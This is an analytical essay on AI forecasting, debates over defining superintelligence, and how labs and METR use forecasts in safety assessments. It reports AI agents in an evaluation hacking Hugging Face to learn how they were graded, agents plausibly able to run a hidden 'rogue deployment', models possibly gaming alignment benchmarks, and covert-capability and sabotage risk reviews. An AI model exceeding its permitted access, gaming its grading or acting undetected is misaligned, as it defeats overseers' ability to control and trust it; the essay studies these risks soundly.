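Whether forecasters underestimated AI also depends on which forecasters are counted. Most of those in Todd's comparison underestimated it, expecting FrontierMath scores of less than 32% by the end of 2026, but respondents to the 2025 survey, who expected 40% by the end of 2025, did not. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

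The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether a 48% hit rate is impressive depends on how difficult the predictions were. The report gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

Scorecards can also credit predictions too early. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as wrong. Only the wrong prediction is settled, because the ones on track can still fail.

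### Milestones that nobody can score

"AI agents will join the workforce" was a popular prediction for 2025. The Ledger counts it as a miss, but someone who had watched programmers hand over their work to agents that year could reasonably call it a hit, because the prediction didn't specify how many agents, in which jobs or with how much supervision.

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was also too vague to prove false. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed a more precise version and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. If that version turns out to be false, Anthropic could still say that it meant something else.

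Even a precisely defined forecast can be hard to check. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. By this she meant that if the leading company fired all its technical staff, progress would slow by less than 25%. No company is likely to run that experiment, so people will have to estimate the slowdown, and they may disagree.

The 2022 tournament avoided the problem by naming a judge. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The question will have a clear answer, but these are partly forecasts of Bostrom's opinion.

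Small probabilities are difficult to test even when the event is well defined. Cotra also gave a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, her Brier score on the question will be 0.000025, and someone who said 5% will score 0.0025. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though one probability is ten times the other.

### From two years to several decades

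A good record over one or two years may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

One reason to expect this is that small differences in growth rate compound. Suppose one forecaster thinks that time horizons double every four months and another thinks every five. After a year, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5, which is less than the possible error in METR's measurements, so the result may not show who was right. After ten years, they differ by a factor of 64.

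Long forecasts also depend on chip supplies, budgets and laws, all of which could change several times by 2050. Someone predicting next year's benchmark scores can usually take these as given. Forecasters can also check dozens of one-year predictions within a few years, while checking a single 25-year forecast takes most of a career. The median date in Cotra's 2020 hardware-based forecast already looks too late, but it took several years of data to see even that.

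When the tournament's next questions are settled in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to score eight-year forecasts and check whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about the rest of the century.

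## Do disputes over "smart" weaken claims about AI risk?

Many warnings about AI concern superintelligence. Since researchers disagree about what intelligence is and how to measure it, some sceptics see little reason to worry. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe only if it became superintelligent.
2. Superintelligence is ill-defined, because intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of.
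3. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are therefore not credible.

Kelly and Pinker argue for the premise about definitions. But even if both premises are true, they support only a weak version of the conclusion. They show at most that the risk is hard to estimate, not that it is small. If nobody can say what superintelligence is, then nobody can calculate its probability, so a forecast such as "10% by 2040" is not credible, and neither is a forecast of nearly zero.

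A word can also have a blurred boundary and still apply clearly to some cases. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that chess programs didn't reach human level on an exact day, but had plainly passed it by the time they could easily beat the world champion. Similarly, Aaronson's imaginary Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster would clearly be superintelligent, whether or not anyone could build one.

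### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of the sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but they do not conclude from this alone that the risk is low. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power. Capability is roughly what a system can do, and power is how much it can change the world.

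Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people became powerful through their tools more than through raw intelligence. A more capable AI system is therefore not automatically more powerful, because its power also depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They also expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new AI methods into products and other organisations then have to adopt them.

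A system's power does depend on more than its capability. A brilliant system with no network connection changes very little if everyone ignores its advice, while a simple computer virus can do enormous damage. It is harder to determine whether a capable system can gain power that nobody meant to give it.

In a small-scale loss-of-control incident in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underrated jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities across tasks, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

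They still think such incidents support their view that AI's dangers will emerge gradually. The behaviour became widely known while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is encouraging, but people are less likely to hear about agents that hide their traces well.

The two researchers' recent work relies less on the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They described advanced AI as transformative and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving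 quickly.

Kapoor and colleagues' main claim is now that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's strongest critics, wrongly assume that a superintelligence would remove such obstacles. Evidence can settle this disagreement. Even if everyone agreed on what superintelligence means, they would still have to find out how fast hospitals and regulators can change.

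### How much intelligence does the danger require?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, but they think a less capable system could also do so, and they describe superintelligence as "plausibly overkill". They use "superhuman AI" to mean a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though top people might still do better at a few tasks. A superintelligence would be so far ahead that neither individuals nor groups could compete with it in any practically important domain. They call these definitions very rough.

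Yudkowsky and Soares rely on simpler claims. They argue that AI will probably acquire whatever allows people, but not chimpanzees, to build rockets and cities, and that it will at some point surpass people. They also argue that powerful AI will probably pursue its own goals stubbornly, because doing so is useful for many tasks. They compare recognizing this danger to seeing a truck coming towards you, which doesn't require a theory of how the engine works.

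The truck comparison is a good answer to the complaint about definitions. It supports the rest of the argument less well, because we know from experience what trucks do to pedestrians and have no such experience with a system smarter than humanity.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), to which Yudkowsky and Soares contributed, makes the same case at greater length. It argues that AI capabilities will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong goals, and that building such systems would be lethally dangerous. The dispute over "smart" mostly concerns whether AI will go well beyond the human level. A sceptic could accept that it will and still doubt that the systems would have dangerous goals. Showing that intelligence has many dimensions would also not show that an AI system's goals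 are safe.

Bensinger and colleagues cite the rapid final advance of Go programs as evidence that AI can quickly surpass human ability. But Go has exact rules, and a program can play itself millions of times, with a clear winner each time. The example shows that human ability is not a natural limit, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly AI could surpass people at diplomacy or running a company.

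The jaggedness of AI abilities also complicates the argument. If people can build cities because they have a bundle of separate abilities, AI might acquire those abilities years apart. People would then have more warning before AI could do everything that matters, but AI might gain the abilities needed for a serious attack while still making mistakes a child would avoid.

The date matters more for deciding how to respond to AI than for judging whether it is dangerous. In August 2025, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any person within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A missed forecast doesn't refute a warning this broad, but the breadth also makes the warning very hard to test. An engineer who knows only that a dam will fail one day has good reason to repair it, but not to evacuate the valley tonight.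 Bensinger and colleagues call for a rapid and aggressive policy response, which is much easier to justify if the danger is close.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three predictions that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Each combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so someone could think that AI will eventually do most AI research, but not by 2028.

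### Risks from particular abilities

Researchers can also describe a risk without using the word "intelligence". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. Critics can dispute the evidence for this conclusion, but a debate about the nature of intelligence would not settle whether it is true.

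Kapoor and Narayanan also prefer to address specific risks. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they want similar investment in defences against biological risks and military AI. They reject what they see as a common assumption in AI safety, that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic because they could cause harm in endless ways. Specific risks are easier to act on, but someone has to identify them first, which can be hard when abilities improve unevenly. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves underestimated AI's progress in cybersecurity.

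An AI system could also be extremely good at an important job without being generally superintelligent. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run AI training across many chips. He does not expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, AI could greatly speed up work on AI without ever meeting a strict definition of superintelligence.

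The table sorts five risk claims by which meaning of "smart" they require: having knowledge and solving problems, learning quickly, or getting things done.

| Risk claim | Which kind of "smart"? | Does it need a date? | Most relevant criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse:** AI helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons | Knowledge and problem solving in one field | No, if current models already have the ability | Test results may overstate how much AI helps in practice |
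| **Limited loss of control:** agents run for a time without people knowing | Getting things done without detection | No for current agents, yes for a claim that future ones will be safe | Evidence about agents' hidden abilities and motives is weak |
| **Permanent loss of control:** people cannot regain control of AI | Getting things done better than people and institutions in the domains that decide who has power | Not to say that it could happen, but yes to decide how urgently to act | Capability does not automatically bring power |
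| **Self-accelerating research:** AI makes AI progress faster and faster | Solving research problems and judging which ones are worth solving | Yes, if the claim is about the next few years | Improvements get harder to find, and experiments need chips |
| **Mass job loss:** AI replaces most workers | All three, across most occupations and at an acceptable cost | Yes, because people adapt more easily to slow change | Abilities are uneven, and organisations change slowly |

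The objection that intelligence has many dimensions does little to weaken the claim about misuse, which requires only one dangerous ability. It is more relevant to the claim about mass job loss, because a system with large gaps in its abilities will leave work for people. Its relevance to the claim about permanent loss of control depends on which gaps remain.

Self-accelerating research doesn't need a general measure of intelligence either. As Chalmers showed, it requires each generation of AI to be better at improving AI, and at whatever else people are worried about. The current argument is about how fast that could happen. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, a forecast that can turn out to be wrong.

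Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Patel bases his case on a comparison with mathematics. Patel thinks that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and that researchers can check many of its results. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply that although AI progress has sped up, each unit of progress costs more than the last.

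Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This counts against the claim that AI can already do the whole job of AI research, though Narayanan thinks AI might overcome these weaknesses in the near future. Smith has come to doubt that the debate about AI safety should be about the intelligence explosion.

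In a September 2026 note, Narayanan used software as a precedent for AI's effect on jobs. On many teams, AI can now write nearly all the code, but the teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Many people had expected software output to explode and companies to stop needing engineers at that point. Narayanan expects other jobs to change in the same way, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise.

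That argument is a reason to expect gradual change, but it doesn't guarantee that most workers will keep their jobs. If the work between the tasks took a tenth of the original time, a company would need far fewer people unless it also produced much more. Narayanan himself predicts that future jobs will be radically different.

### Safety policies that depend on forecasts

AI companies already use forecasts in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research, which the company meets if such research is observed or expected to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares several of the company's recent statements. In an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 9 November technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said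 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

The next day, Anthropic said in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on results from existing ones. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because the technical report assessed only Mythos 5.2 and the amendment concerned future research.

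Counting expected progress is reasonable because a company needs months of data to confirm that its pace has doubled, and by then the faster research may have produced several new models. METR estimated that, mostly because of AI, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast, which was close enough to a doubling that waiting for certainty would have gained little. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, almost four months before the announcement. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

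A threshold based on expectations also gives the company more room for judgement, which outsiders cannot easily check. In its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

Reassuring judgements can also depend on forecasts. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for its models as of July. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They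 called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also starts its misalignment argument with limited capabilities, claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them do harmful things unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models scale up, and that its models might already have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

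A judgement based on AI's limited capabilities holds only while those limits remain. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous plan required an agent to do, undetected, work that would take a human 160 hours, and agents could now manage five hours' worth. Closing that gap would take five doublings, or 18 months if the length doubled every 3.6 months and 35 months if it doubled every seven. If agents could already do 20 hours' worth undetected, the gap would close in 11 months at the faster rate. METR usually measures time horizons on tidy tasks that agents don't need to hide, so its doubling times may not hold for covert work.

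One way to address this problem is to state which future models a judgement covers. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company extended this conclusion to later models within a specified scope. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company had by then raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

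The same post says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. Failing a test of dangerous abilities is evidence that a model lacks them. Once models pass nearly every task, the company loses this important reassurance and needs a harder test or another kind of evidence.

Evidence about a model's intentions is no easier to get. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have only taught the models to game them. She thinks it is hard to confidently put an upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead.

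People who doubt that anyone can measure AI capabilities should distrust claims that AI will remain too weak to cause harm as much as claims that it will soon be dangerous, when those claims rely on capability scores.

### Acting too early and waiting too long

Acting on a bad projection can do damage. A health service that had believed Hinton's prediction and stopped training radiologists would now have too few. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their 2025 essay that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, AI's harms would resemble those of earlier technologies, such as greater inequality. One such measure, restricting advanced AI to a few companies, could give those companies too much power.

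Waiting for an agreed definition is risky too. The Hugging Face break-in happened while researchers were still arguing about whether human-level AI had arrived, and settling the argument would not have prevented it. An agreed definition would not produce agreement about the future either. Sarma et al. found that even colleagues with similar backgrounds and the same evidence and definitions often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

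How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on what it would justify. As a rough rule, a precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the size of the loss, and C is the precaution's total cost, including its side effects. Suppose the loss is 1,000 units and each of three precautions would remove a tenth of the risk. A precaution that costs 1 unit is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1%. The threshold rises to 20% for one that costs 20 units and 50% for one that costs 50.

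If experts' estimates range from 5% to 40%, all the experts should support the cheapest precaution and none should support the most expensive, so they need to settle their disagreement only for the one in the middle. The calculation is much less helpful for human extinction, because people disagree about how large a loss to assign it, and a large enough figure can justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning also means that C may be much larger than it looks, and a badly chosen precaution could even make r negative.

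Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners prepare for a plausible attack with serious consequences even if they disagree about how likely it is. The RAND report recommends a similar approach to AI, with different kinds of evidence for different decisions. New capabilities should prompt safety and security measures if they change the risk, for example by giving cyberattackers an advantage over defenders. Policies for workers can respond to changes in the labour market as they appear.

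The report also recommends deciding in advance which events should make governments reconsider their plans. Its two examples are AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither example requires a definition of superintelligence, but both need a precise test.

The trigger for software projects shows why. If the 40-hour horizon reported in November doubles every 3.6 months, then by about March 2027 agents will have a 50% chance of completing a two-week task. Requiring 80% reliability could delay that by about a year, if the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as wide as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. But agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler by early 2026, and someone could reasonably say these projects met the condition.

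People who disagree about superintelligence may still agree on what regulators should watch for. Narayanan thinks regulators should pay more attention to AI research that runs without any human involvement than to superintelligence or to how much computing power a company uses. He quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that developers should not pursue it until they can do so safely. Anthropic publishes a chart of how far it has automated its own research, and the highest level, level 5, was still at 0% in September. Narayanan found the meaning of level 5 unclear, but took it to be that AI carries out individual tasks with full autonomy, which is still a long way from AI building its own successor.
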